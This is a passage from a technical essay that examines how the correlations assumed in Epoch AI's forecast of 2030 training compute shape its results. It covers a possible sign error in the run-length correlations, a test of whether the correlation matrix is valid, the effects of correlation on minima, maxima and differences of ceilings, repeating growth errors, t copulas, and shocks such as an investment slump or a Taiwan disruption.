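A ρ of 0.5 is a fairly loose connection. If power growth is at its 90th percentile, chip production growth is expected to be at about its 70th. In two simulated futures picked at random, the one with faster power growth also has faster chip production growth 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the inputs were independent. The figure is 60% for a ρ of 0.3 and 75% for 0.7. With a ρ of −0.7, the future with faster gains in chip efficiency has the longer training run 25% of the time.

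Power growth appears in four of the nine pairs, and the power ceiling is very sensitive to it because AI gets only the data centre capacity that other uses leave. If other uses grow 8% a year from 37 gigawatts, AI has about 12 gigawatts in 2030 when total capacity grows 10% a year, 34 at 15%, and 134 at 30%. A threefold range in the growth rate therefore produces an elevenfold range in power for AI, so any parameter correlated with power growth is also correlated with much of the uncertainty in the power ceiling.

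The model calculates the largest training run that many linked data centres could support, which is the smaller of the limits set by their power and by the bandwidth between them. It then uses either this result or the largest run that a single campus could support, whichever is larger. Epoch AI expected bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits per second, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. These limits are roughly ten times higher than those for power, so bandwidth rarely sets the limit and its correlation of 0.3 has little effect.

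The correlation for campus size matters more when power grows slowly. At 10% growth, a developer with 26% of AI capacity would have about 3 gigawatts spread over many sites, and a single large campus might provide as much. But the assumed correlation makes large campuses less common when growth is slow, so the campus is less useful as a fallback than it would be if campus size and power growth were independent.

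The three correlations for data all have the same reason, and the data estimates are also related in a way that isn't shown in the table. Epoch AI assumed that an image and a second of video are each worth between 2 and 290 tokens of text, and it took the upper figure for video from its estimate for images. If 290 is far too high for an image, it is probably too high for a second of video as well, even if Epoch AI has counted the stocks of images and video correctly.

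### The pairs left at zero

The table names nine inputs, which form 36 pairs, and leaves the correlation at zero for 27 of them. Eighteen of those 27 combine a kind of data with a hardware input or run length. Zero seems reasonable for these eighteen, since the amount of text on the internet has little to do with how fast utilities build.

In some of the other nine pairs, the two parameters probably depend on each other. The forecast gives chip efficiency no correlation with the growth of power or of chip production, although slow progress in efficiency would give developers a reason to seek more power and more chips. It also gives campus size no correlation with chip production, although a developer needs a great many chips to fill a 5-gigawatt campus.

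A zero in the table also means that two inputs are uncorrelated overall, not just that they have no direct link. Campus size and chip production each have a correlation of 0.5 with power growth, so we might expect them to be somewhat correlated through it. To cancel this indirect link, the copula needs a partial correlation of −0.37 between them once power growth is fixed. Among simulated futures with the same power growth, those with larger campuses tend to have slower growth in chip production. None of the reasons Epoch AI gives suggests this pattern. An entry of about 0.26 would have meant that power growth was the only link between the two inputs.

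The table omits several other uncertain inputs, including utilisation, the developer's share of supply and the growth of non-AI computing. The model caps non-AI growth at the growth rate of total data-centre capacity instead of correlating it with other inputs. Epoch AI notes that cloud providers could shift capacity from other uses to AI if AI proved more profitable. Non-AI growth would then be low when AI demand is high, but the table has no entry for this relationship.

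Epoch AI treated the developer's share differently from growth, using one estimate for both chips and power because, as a note explains, power capacity and number of chips are strongly correlated. Using a single draw for both shares gives them a correlation of 1, so a company always has the same share of total power as of total chips, even though the totals themselves are only loosely connected.

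The table is also unclear about which measure of chip efficiency it means. The power ceiling depends on operations per watt, which Epoch AI expected to grow 1.28x a year, and the chip ceiling depends on operations per chip, which it expected to grow 1.44x a year. The entry of −0.7 is for "GPU efficiency growth", which suggests operations per watt, but the reason given for the entry refers to GPU performance in general and cites a theory about operations per dollar. Operations per watt, per chip and per dollar all describe the same chips, so if one grows slowly, the others probably will too. If the model samples them separately, it also needs correlations between them.

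Better algorithms affect the forecast only through a judgement about how long training runs will last. Epoch AI thought runs longer than a year were unlikely because developers would want to adopt improved methods, and its range of two to nine months reflects this. The simulation does not vary algorithmic progress from one simulated future to the next.

### A sign that contradicts its reason

The two correlations of 0.5 for run length do not fit the reasons given for them. If developers train for longer when power or chips are scarce, then slower growth in either should go with longer runs, so both correlations should be negative. The positive values printed in the table imply that runs tend to be longer in futures where power and chips are more plentiful.

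The logic is the same in the next row of the table, where slow growth in chip efficiency leads to longer runs, but the correlation has the opposite sign, at −0.7. Epoch AI may have left out two minus signs when it prepared the table. Or it may have thought of the inputs as the severity of each shortage, which would make the correlation positive, and then labelled them as growth.

Epoch AI's other work also supports a negative correlation. In its later forecast of power demand with EPRI, Epoch AI identified limits on run length as the main reason demand could rise faster than the past trend, since developers who cannot train for longer need more power at once. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* treats longer runs and larger clusters as two ways to reach the same scale, and longer runs as the easier way.

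High profits from AI could also produce a positive correlation, because developers might build more power plants, buy more chips and tolerate longer runs. Run length and cluster size have risen together in the past, from 12 hours on 8 GPUs for the original transformer in 2017 to about two months on 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. But under the theory behind the −0.7, fast-growing budgets make runs shorter, and Epoch AI gives scarcity, not profit, as its reason.

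The published text does not settle which sign the simulation used. The model's code, to which the appendix links, would do so directly. The published ranges provide an indirect check, because the chip ceiling is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by run length. The estimate of 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents is a 20-fold range, and two to nine months is a 4.5-fold range. About a tenfold part of the range for chips comes from uncertainty about production growth, the input that has a correlation with run length. If all these quantities are roughly lognormal, the three possible signs lead to clearly different ranges for the ceiling:

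| Correlation between run length and chip production growth | Width of the 80% interval for the chip ceiling |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16-fold |
| 0 | 29-fold |
| +0.5 | 47-fold |
| Published ceiling, 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 50-fold |

If training duration and cluster size were negatively correlated, the range in FLOP would be narrower than the range in chips, because long runs would make up for small clusters. The published FLOP range is more than twice as wide as the chip range. Utilisation is also uncertain, but it would have to vary 16-fold to widen the FLOP range for a correlation of −0.5 to the published one, and it normally varies by less than a factor of two. The power figures are also evidence against a negative correlation, since a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, or about 22-fold, becomes a 100-fold range in FLOP.

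The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI rounded its figures heavily, and rounding alone might account for the difference between zero and +0.5. A correlation of −0.5 is much harder to reconcile with the figures, so the simulation probably used the positive values in the table. If the stated reasons are right and the signs are wrong, the published ranges for the power and chip ceilings are too wide.

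### Can all nine hold at once?

Some combinations of correlations are impossible. If A rises with B and B rises with C, then A and C cannot be strongly opposed. Suppose each variable has a variance of 1, the correlations of A with B and of B with C are both 0.9, and that of A with C is −0.9. The variance of A − B + C would be

3 − 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 + 2 × (−0.9) = −2.4

Variance cannot be negative, so no three variables can have these correlations. A correlation matrix is positive definite if every weighted sum of the variables has a positive variance, except when all the weights are zero. Equivalently, all of the matrix's eigenvalues are positive. Without this property, the Cholesky decomposition fails, and neither copula sampling nor reordering can proceed. Some programs then substitute the nearest valid matrix, as one of Vose Software's functions does, so the correlations in the simulation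 may differ from those the forecaster chose.

Epoch AI's matrix can be tested by hand. The three kinds of data are unconnected to the rest, and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair of them is possible. Among the other six inputs, campus size and bandwidth are linked only to power growth, and chip efficiency is linked only to run length. This allows us to remove these three inputs by subtracting their squared correlations from the variances of the inputs they are linked to. Power growth keeps 1 − 0.268 − 0.098 = 0.634, and run length keeps 1 − 0.514 = 0.486. Chip production growth still has its full variance of 1, and the correlations between the remaining three are all 0.518. The determinant is

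0.634 × 0.486 + 2 × 0.518³ − 0.518² × (0.634 + 0.486 + 1) ≈ 0.02

This determinant is positive, as are the smaller ones that the test requires, so the matrix is valid. But the determinant would be 1 if the six inputs were independent, and the smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.02, so the matrix is close to invalid. It would have failed the test if Epoch AI had set the correlation between run length and chip efficiency below about −0.73, for example at −0.75, instead of at −0.7.

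The test also restricts how someone could correct the signs. Changing both of run length's 0.5 correlations to −0.5 leaves the determinant the same, so the corrected matrix is as valid as the printed one, but changing only one makes the matrix invalid. With the other entries fixed, the correlation between run length and power growth can only lie between about −0.01 and 0.53.

The margin is narrow because the other inputs almost determine run length. Chip efficiency accounts for 51% of its variance on the normal scale, and power and chip production growth account for another 35%. Campus size and bandwidth have zero correlation with run length, but including them brings the total to 95% because they help separate the part of power growth that is related to run length from the part that is not. Once the other five inputs are drawn, the 80% range for run length shrinks from 4.5-fold to about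 1.4-fold. Epoch AI probably did not believe run length was so predictable. Clemen and Reilly warn that a matrix close to failure can produce such deceptively narrow conditional distributions, which may contradict what the expert believes.

### Judgement and evidence

Epoch AI's correlations appear to be judgements rather than estimates from data, since the table gives an argument for each value but no figures to support it. All nine have a size of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which seem to stand for weak, moderate and strong.

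People can judge correlations to some extent. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about three pairs of financial returns whose correlations over 20 years were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The students put the pairs in the right order on average but underestimated the two strong correlations. They answered by stating the correlation directly, by estimating how often two quantities would be higher together, and by predicting the percentile of one quantity from the percentile of the other. The average error was about 0.25 with each method.

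This was a small pilot study, and the students were judging returns that recur every month, whereas a forecaster of AI compute has to judge a single future. If Epoch AI's correlation of 0.5 were off by up to 0.25 in either direction, the correct value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Of two randomly chosen futures, the one with faster power growth would then also have faster chip growth between 58% and 78% of the time.

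Modelers usually check whether such errors matter by changing the correlations and rerunning the model. Clemen and Reilly did this for a hypothetical airline's decision to buy a plane. They raised each of four correlations by 0.25, lowered it by 0.25, or left it alone, which made 81 combinations, and only five were impossible. The same test on the six correlations between hardware inputs and run length in Epoch AI's table gives 729 combinations, and about three-quarters of them are impossible. A forecaster therefore has to change several entries together, or fill in some of the zeros, to get a valid matrix.

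Data on past growth would help only a little in estimating the correlation between power and chips. Even with ten years of reliable annual figures and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. Annual figures could also miss a connection that appears only over six years, because power capacity often takes longer to build than chips.

Revisions to forecasts may be more useful. Utilities, chip manufacturers and market analysts update their projections several times a year. If upward revisions to chip forecasts usually come with upward revisions to forecasts of power several years ahead, that is fairly direct evidence that the uncertainties are connected. Comparing countries or companies would add observations, although companies that share a supplier or a grid are not independent cases.

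Epoch AI's database of models gives training times, hardware and release dates for some entries. Clusters and training times both grew over the years, so a simple correlation between them across all models would be positive even if developers always treated the two as substitutes. A better test would compare models from the same year and check whether developers with less hardware trained for longer. It would also need to account for how ambitious each project was, since a developer building a small model needs neither a large cluster nor a long run.

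The −0.7 is the only entry that cites a theory and the only one that researchers have tested against data. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared the theory with past training runs, as described earlier, and also drew on correspondence with people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. They said that they and other researchers gave little thought to delaying a run to wait for better hardware. A correlation as strong as −0.7 is therefore hard to justify for runs well below the theory's upper limits, although the limits remain plausible.

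Vose Software recommends rank correlation only for dependencies that have a small effect on the result. To check this, it suggests running the model once with the chosen correlation and once with zero, and using a more precise method if the results differ substantially. For run length, a more precise method would be an equation for how long developers choose to train, given the power and chip supply already sampled. The forecaster would then have to state how strongly developers respond to a shortage, and the sign of the correlation would follow from the equation.

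## What ignoring correlation does to the range of outcomes

No published forecast of training compute seems to report results both with and without its correlations, though Vose Software's check would be easy to run with Epoch AI's code. The published ranges allow a rough estimate of the difference.

The effect of ignoring correlation depends on how the model combines its inputs. If the model multiplies two inputs, ignoring a positive correlation between them makes the range of outcomes too narrow but doesn't change the median. If it subtracts one from the other, ignoring the correlation makes the range too wide. If it takes the lower of two ceilings, ignoring the correlation shifts the centre of the range as well as changing its width.

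### Multiplying inputs

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the inputs' logarithms, so for two inputs A and B

variance of log(A × B) = variance of log A + variance of log B + 2 × covariance

The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A forecaster who ignores correlation drops this last term. If both inputs are lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), an 80% interval is always 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the widths W follow the same rule:

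W² = W_A² + W_B² + 2ρ × W_A × W_B

If data-centre power grows 10% to 30% a year for six years, it ends up between 1.77 and 4.83 times its starting level, a 2.7-fold range, or 0.44 orders of magnitude. Run lengths of two to nine months span 0.65 orders of magnitude. If power and run length are uncorrelated, the interval for their product spans √(0.44² + 0.65²), or about 0.78 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 6 from the 10th percentile to the 90th. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 9, and with −0.5 it is 4.

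The median is the same in all three cases, but the mean increases with the width of the distribution because a wider lognormal has a longer upper tail. The mean is 1.28 times the median with no correlation and 1.44 times the median with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would therefore raise the forecast of someone who reports means.

The error grows with the number of inputs, because two inputs form one pair and four form six. For n inputs with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the logarithm is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With ρ at 0.5, ignoring the correlation makes the interval on the logarithmic scale 18% too narrow for two inputs and 37% too narrow for four.

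### The lower of two ceilings

A run has to fit under both the power ceiling and the chip ceiling, so the model takes the minimum. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the maximum of two correlated normal variables, and changing a few signs gives the minimum. Let the logarithms of the two ceilings have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Then define

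a² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ and α = (μ₁ − μ₂) / a

Here a is the standard deviation of the gap between the two ceilings. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area below it up to a given point. The lower ceiling then has

mean = μ₁Φ(−α) + μ₂Φ(α) − aφ(α)

mean square = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(−α) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(α) − (μ₁ + μ₂)aφ(α)

and its variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Φ(−α) is the probability that the first ceiling is the lower one, so the mean starts as a weighted average of the two ceilings. The last term lowers it, because in each simulated future the model picks whichever ceiling happens to be lower.

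If the ceilings have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean simplifies to

μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

Suppose both ceilings are centred on 2e29 FLOP with a 100-fold interval, so that σ is 0.78 orders of magnitude. If they are independent, the lower of the two is centred on 7e28, about a third of that value. With a correlation of 0.5 the centre rises to 1e29, and with a correlation of 1 it is 2e29, the same as for either ceiling alone.

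In the 2030 forecast, the ceilings are not equal. The published range for power, 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, has its midpoint on a logarithmic scale at 2e29. The one for chips is 1e29 to 5e30, with a stated centre of 9e29. Treating both as lognormal gives means of 29.30 and 29.95 and standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.66, in powers of ten. With no correlation, a is 1.02, α is −0.64, and the mean of the lower ceiling is

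29.30 × 0.74 + 29.95 × 0.26 − 1.02 × 0.325 = 29.14

which is 1.4e29 FLOP. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation between the ceilings | Centre of the lower ceiling (FLOP) | 80% interval | Chance that power is the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2e29 | 32-fold | 70% |
| 0 | 1.4e29 | 48-fold | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.7e29 | 72-fold | 81% |
| 1 | 2.0e29 | 100-fold | Almost 100% |

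Positive correlation between the power and chip ceilings widens the range of outcomes, nearly all of it at the top. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 leaves the 10th percentile at about 1.9e28 FLOP but raises the 90th from 9e29 to 1.4e30. A shortage of one resource, usually power, is enough to keep a run small, and a low power ceiling is about as likely whatever the chip supply. A very large run needs both resources to be plentiful, which happens more often when they are correlated. The chance that the two ceilings allow more than 1e30 FLOP rises from 9% to 14%, while the chance that they allow 2e29 rises only from 42% to 47%.

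The formulas give the exact mean and variance, but reading an 80% interval off them assumes that the lower ceiling is lognormal, which is only approximately true. The same problem arises in chip design, where a logic gate waits for its last input signal and engineers need the distribution of the maximum delay. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, found that the normal approximation is very poor when the standard deviations differ a lot, as with 1 and 10. Mishagli, Koskin and Blokhina (2024), in *Gate-Level Statistical Timing Analysis*, also describe the exact distribution of gate delays as strongly non-normal. The approximation is accurate for standard deviations as close as 0.78 and 0.66. The exact distribution gives the same intervals, 48-fold and 72-fold, with medians of 1.5e29 and 1.7e29.

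The choice of centre for the power ceiling matters about as much as the correlation. If that centre is 3e29, as in Epoch AI's worked example, the lower of the two ceilings is centred on 1.8e29 with no correlation and 2.3e29 with a correlation of 0.5, on either side of the headline figure of 2e29. Adding the data ceiling lowers the centre by about another 30%. The data ceiling has a far higher median than the other two, but its range is so wide that it sometimes falls below both. In general, the median of the lowest ceiling is below the median of every individual ceiling, unless one resource is almost always the scarcest.

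### Removing every correlation

In the table above, only the correlation between the two final ceilings changes. Removing the correlations from Epoch AI's table would also narrow the range of each ceiling, because run length is correlated at 0.5 with both growth in power and growth in chip production.

We can approximate the whole change from the widths of the main inputs. In orders of magnitude, these are 0.65 for run length, 0.4 for the developer's share, about 1.05 for the effect of power growth on AI capacity and about 1.0 for chip production growth. For the power ceiling, the correlation of 0.5 between run length and power growth accounts for 2 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 1.05, or 0.68, of the total squared width of 4. Ignoring that correlation narrows the interval from 100-fold to about 66-fold. The same calculation for chips narrows the interval from 50-fold to about 30-fold.

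Ignoring the correlations between inputs also lowers the correlation between the two ceilings, from about 0.5 to about 0.2. Run length and the developer's share, which both ceilings use, contribute 0.58 to the covariance, measured in the same squared widths. The correlation between power and chip growth adds 0.52, and run length's correlations with the two growth rates add 0.67. These sum to 1.77, and dividing by the product of the published widths, which is 3.4, gives a correlation of about 0.5. Dividing only the 0.58 from the shared inputs by the product of the narrower widths gives about 0.2.

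| Correlations between inputs | Between the ceilings | Centre of the lower ceiling (FLOP) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.5 | 1.7e29 | About 70-fold |
| None | 0.2 | 1.6e29 | About 40-fold |
| As printed, but with run length's two 0.5s changed to −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7e29 | About 30-fold |

The centre of the forecast hardly moves, because weaker correlation between the ceilings lowers it about as much as narrower ranges for the individual ceilings raise it. The overall range narrows from about 70-fold to about 40-fold. If the run-length correlations have the wrong signs, as Epoch AI's own reasoning suggests, then leaving out all the correlations would have given a range closer to the right one than including them did.

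This estimate leaves out chip efficiency, which has a correlation of −0.7 with run length. Including it would narrow the range. The estimate also ignores the single-campus option and every cap in the model. Rerunning the code would determine the size of the effect, but the order of the three cases should stay the same because it follows from the signs of the covariances.

### The larger of two power supplies

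For power, the model also takes a maximum, using the larger of the training runs that a network of linked data centres and a single campus would allow. The network would allow a run of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, and the campus 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Clark's formulas apply again, with the signs changed for a maximum.

If the two are independent, the larger of them is centred on 3.0e29 FLOP with a 43-fold interval. With a correlation of 0.5, the centre falls to 2.4e29 FLOP and the interval widens to 64-fold. Positive correlation lowers the centre of a maximum because the campus tends to be low when the alternative is low, but it raises the centre of a minimum.

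This time, correlation mainly affects the low end of the range. The network alone has a 10th percentile of 2e28 FLOP. Adding a campus raises that to about 5e28 if the two are independent, but only to about 3e28 if their correlation is 0.5. The 90th percentile stays close to 2e30 in both cases, because the campus rarely matters when the network is large.

Epoch AI gives the same rounded range, 2e28 to 2e30, for linked data centres and for power overall. If the campus option were largely independent of the linked data centres, we would expect the overall range to have a visibly higher low end. It probably doesn't because the two options share run lengths, campus size and power growth have an assumed correlation of 0.5, and the figures are heavily rounded.

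### Subtracting non-AI demand

Power for AI is total data-centre capacity minus other uses, and for a difference the covariance has the opposite sign:

variance of (total − other) = variance of total + variance of other − 2 × covariance

A positive correlation now narrows the range. If total capacity grows 10% to 30% a year from 40 gigawatts, it reaches 71 to 193 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI cites forecasts that non-AI demand will grow 8% to 11% a year, which would raise it from 37 gigawatts to between 59 and 69. Suppose this range is also an 80% interval.

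| Correlation between total and non-AI capacity | Power left for AI, 10th to 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 124 GW | About 10-fold |
| 0 | 6 to 129 GW | About 20-fold |
| −1 | Under 2 to 134 GW | About 80-fold |

The three ranges differ little in gigawatts, but the ratio of the high end to the low end differs greatly among them. At the low end, two numbers of about 70 gigawatts nearly cancel, so a change of a few gigawatts in either one changes the remainder by a large factor. The power ceiling in FLOP is proportional to that remainder, so each range has the same ratio in FLOP as in gigawatts. The median is about 30 gigawatts in all three.

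The model caps non-AI growth at the rate of total growth, which partly guards against the effects of ignoring correlation. When the total grows 10% a year, other uses can take at most 66 gigawatts, leaving at least 5 for AI. At the low end, the cap has much the same effect as a positive correlation. A forecaster who drew the two growth rates independently and left out the cap would produce some futures in which AI has no power.

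The sign of the correlation is less clear. A strong economy or easier grid connections would raise both kinds of demand, making the correlation positive, but a shift of cloud capacity to AI during a boom would make it negative. The choice of sign matters mainly for the pessimistic end of the forecast, because the 90th percentile is between 124 and 134 gigawatts in every case.

### Growth errors that repeat

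An input can also be correlated with itself from one year to the next. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of yearly growth is typically off by s on a logarithmic scale, where errors add from year to year. If each year's error is independent, high and low years partly offset each other, and the total error after six years is typically √6 × s, or about 2.4s. If the same error repeats every year, the total is 6s. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of years gives about 4.6s.

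Treating each year's growth rate as independent greatly narrows the range of outcomes for fast-growing inputs. If chip production grows 30% to 100% a year and the same rate applies in all six years, production at the end has a 13-fold range. If a forecaster draws a new rate from the same range each year, the range at the end is only 2.9-fold. For total data-centre power, the corresponding ranges are 2.7-fold and 1.5-fold. Treating years as independent shrinks the range for chip production by more than any of the correlations between different inputs would.

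Epoch AI's model treats each growth rate as a single uncertain number for the whole period, so it assumes that an error in one year's growth repeats in every other year. This is reasonable if 30% to 100% describes uncertainty about average growth over the period, but it would exaggerate the range of outcomes if those figures described how much growth varies from year to year. The figures rest on evidence of both kinds. TSMC's packaging capacity had grown 30% to 100% in recent individual years, while the forecasts from chip companies covered several years at a time.

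Data on other technologies suggest that real errors lie between the two extremes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested a simple forecasting rule on the costs of 53 improving technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. The rule takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it. The test pretended to stand at each past date in turn, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with what happened, which produced 6,391 forecasts. If yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to

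τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly offset each other. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that repeats every year, so this term grows with the square of the forecast's length. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For a six-year forecast based on 14 years of data, the terms are 6 and 2.6, so most of the squared error comes from new shocks. With four years of data, they are 6 and 9, and most of it comes from misjudging the trend.

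The observed squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. The model fit well when 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between consecutive changes. Estimating the carry-over directly from the cost data gave only about 25%. That estimate is unreliable because the series were short, but the 63% may also be compensating for other faults in the model, such as failing to account for changes in trend.

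The paper's solar panel forecast shows how much persistence can matter for unlikely outcomes. It gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling by about 10% a year. Setting the carry-over to zero in the same formula reduces that probability to a little over 1%.

A forecast error in one year can also reverse in the next. If a data centre due to open in December opens in January instead, growth falls short of the forecast in the first year and exceeds it in the second. Such delays matter a great deal in a one-year forecast but mostly cancel out over six years. A shortage of electrical transformers or grid connections lasts longer and lowers growth for several years in a row.

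### Adding up delays

Some AI forecasts add uncertain amounts of time instead of multiplying growth rates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will match the best human engineers at coding for AI research, at much higher speed and lower cost. One of its models adds the times needed to close seven gaps in ability, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. The model samples these times with a positive correlation because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too.

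Positive correlation widens the range of a sum because the covariance adds to the variance. Lifland's 10th percentiles for the seven gaps add up to about 6 months, and the 90th percentiles to about 295 months, measured at the 2024 pace of progress. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, those totals would be the 10th and 90th percentiles of the sum. If the gaps were independent, there would be a one in ten million chance of all seven falling at or below their 10th percentiles, and the sum's 10th percentile would be higher and its 90th percentile lower.

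A later update lists how much each of seven changes to the model shifted the median date. The largest, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, delayed it by 13 months in one version of the model and 8 in the other. The update doesn't list the effect of removing the correlation. Lifland and Jurkovic needed only 5,000 simulations to test each change, so adding that comparison would take little compute.

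### Effects by operation

In the table, widths are ratios of the 90th percentile to the 10th in the examples above.

| Operation | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (power growth × run length) | Same median, wider range | Same median, narrower range | 4 at −0.5, 6 at 0, 9 at 0.5 |
| Minimum (power or chip ceiling) | Higher centre, wider range | Lower centre, narrower range | 32 at −0.5, 48 at 0, 72 at 0.5 |
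| Maximum (network or single campus) | Lower centre, wider range | Higher centre, narrower range | 29 at −0.5, 43 at 0, 64 at 0.5 |
| Difference (total minus non-AI power) | Same mean, narrower range | Same mean, wider range | 80 at −1, 20 at 0, 10 at 1 |
| Growth over six years (chip production) | Same median, wider range | Same median, narrower range | 2.9 at 0, 13 at 1 |
| Sum (gaps in ability) | Same mean, wider range | Same mean, narrower range | 47 at 1 |

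## Shared shocks and dependence of unknown strength

A rank correlation of 0.5 between power growth and chip production growth can arise in many ways. The two inputs might be loosely linked in every simulated future, or they might share exactly the same percentile in half of the futures and be unrelated in the rest. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the half-and-half construction as one way to match a chosen correlation. The difference matters most at the extremes. When chip production growth is in its bottom 1%, the chance that power growth is also in its bottom 1% is just over 50% with the half-and-half construction and about 14% with the Gaussian copula that Epoch AI used in 2024.

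### Joint extremes

Tail dependence measures how often two inputs are extreme together. When input A is below its u-th percentile, input B has some probability of being below its own u-th percentile. The coefficient of lower tail dependence is the limit of that probability as u falls to zero.

For a Gaussian copula, the limit is zero for any correlation below 1. The t copula, which comes from Student's t distribution, has a second parameter, ν (the degrees of freedom). Its joint extremes are more common when ν is small, and it approaches the Gaussian copula as ν grows. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its coefficient as

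λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1) × (1 − r) / (1 + r)))

where r is the correlation and T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The table uses r = 0.518, the value that corresponds to Epoch AI's rank correlation of 0.5, and ν = 4. Each entry is the chance that power growth is below the given percentile when chip production growth is.

| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
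|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| 1st | 1% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.1th | 0.1% | 6% | 27% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 26% |

The Gaussian copula's tail dependence has a limit of zero, but this doesn't make the inputs independent at the extremes a forecaster cares about. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* also draws this distinction. At the 1st percentile, the Gaussian copula makes a joint shortfall 14 times as likely as independence would, and the t copula makes it twice as likely as the Gaussian copula does.

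Banks face a similar problem when they estimate how many loans will default together. *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures* (2026) compares a Gaussian and a Student copula with the same overall dependence. For borrowers with a 0.1% chance of default, the correlation between defaults is 0.006 under the Gaussian copula and fourteen times as high under the Student copula.

To simulate a t copula, according to the manual for aggregate, the computer draws correlated normal numbers as before, then divides all of them by √(S/ν), where S is a single random number from a chi-squared distribution. When S is small, every input moves farther from its median at once.

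That shared divisor also links inputs that should be unrelated. With ν = 4 and a correlation of zero, if power falls below its 1st percentile, internet text has a 9.5% chance of doing the same, instead of the 1% chance it would have if the two were independent. The t copula also makes joint extreme highs as likely as joint extreme lows, and makes it more common for one input to be very high while another is very low. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) constructs a grouped version, which lets dependence vary more between inputs, and a skewed version.

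Joint lows affect a training run less than the table suggests, and they make a shortage less likely. A single shortage can keep a run small, so the risk depends on the chance that at least one of two inputs is below its 5th percentile. This is 10% minus the chance that both are, or 8.7% with the Gaussian copula and 8.3% with the t copula. The t copula gives the lower figure because its shortages coincide more often, which leaves more futures with no shortage. As with ordinary correlation, the effect is larger at the top of the range.

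### Three shocks

In its 2025 report, Epoch AI listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI growth might depart from its trend. Each would affect several inputs, but not the same ones.

Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that developers will have to postpone or cancel many announced projects, because the build-out increasingly depends on borrowing and lenders are losing confidence. A fall in investment would reduce chip orders within months and new power a few years later, since plants already under construction would mostly be finished. Training runs might get longer, because a developer whose budget grows slowly gains less by waiting to start.

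The developer with the most chips might not suffer much in a slump. Baker (2026), in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?*, lists changes in share prices in the week of the US midterm elections in November. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 15.4%, the memory maker Micron 22.0% and Nvidia 8.8%, while Amazon gained 7.9% and Microsoft 1.7%. Oracle, which lacks a hugely profitable business outside AI, fell 11.2%. One week of share prices is weak evidence about capacity in 2030, but these changes fit a slump in which total supply falls and the richest companies' share of it rises. The forecast samples that share independently of growth, so it cannot represent such an offset.

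A slump would also affect the rest of the economy. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. It concludes that, other things being equal, losing this boost would slow the economy without shrinking it. Non-AI demand for data centres would then grow a little more slowly, which would free some power for AI.

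A halt in TSMC's production in Taiwan would cut off nearly all leading AI chips but would not affect American power plants at first. In the correlated simulation, however, power growth is above its median in only 11% of the futures where chip production growth is in its bottom 5%. A Gaussian copula with a positive correlation therefore makes this combination of weak chip growth and strong power growth rare, however likely a forecaster thinks a disruption in Taiwan is.

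Suppose the installed stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.3x a year, and a disruption eliminates one year of growth. The stock would end up at 1/2.3, or 43%, of its expected size. In the central case of the 2024 forecast, there are about five times as many chips as the available power can run, so the largest possible training run would not shrink. If the comparison uses worldwide power and faster efficiency gains, the chips need 23 gigawatts and 16 are available. Losing 57% of the chips would then cut the largest training run by nearly 40%. Developers could recover part of the loss by training for longer.

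The effects of binding regulation depend on what the rules restrict. Limits on building data centres would reduce available power first and chip orders soon after. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributes a record one-day points fall in Taiwan's stock index to uncertainty about US data-centre policy after the midterms. Investors evidently expect US data-centre rules to affect Asian chipmakers.

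A legal cap on training compute would instead act as another ceiling. In futures where it was the lowest ceiling, neither power nor chips would affect the size of the run. Developers could use the spare chips for experiments, so algorithmic efficiency might improve faster while training compute stayed at the cap.

| Input | Investment falls | Taiwan disruption | Limits on data centres | Cap on training compute |
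|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Lower | Much lower | Lower, after a delay | Little direct change |
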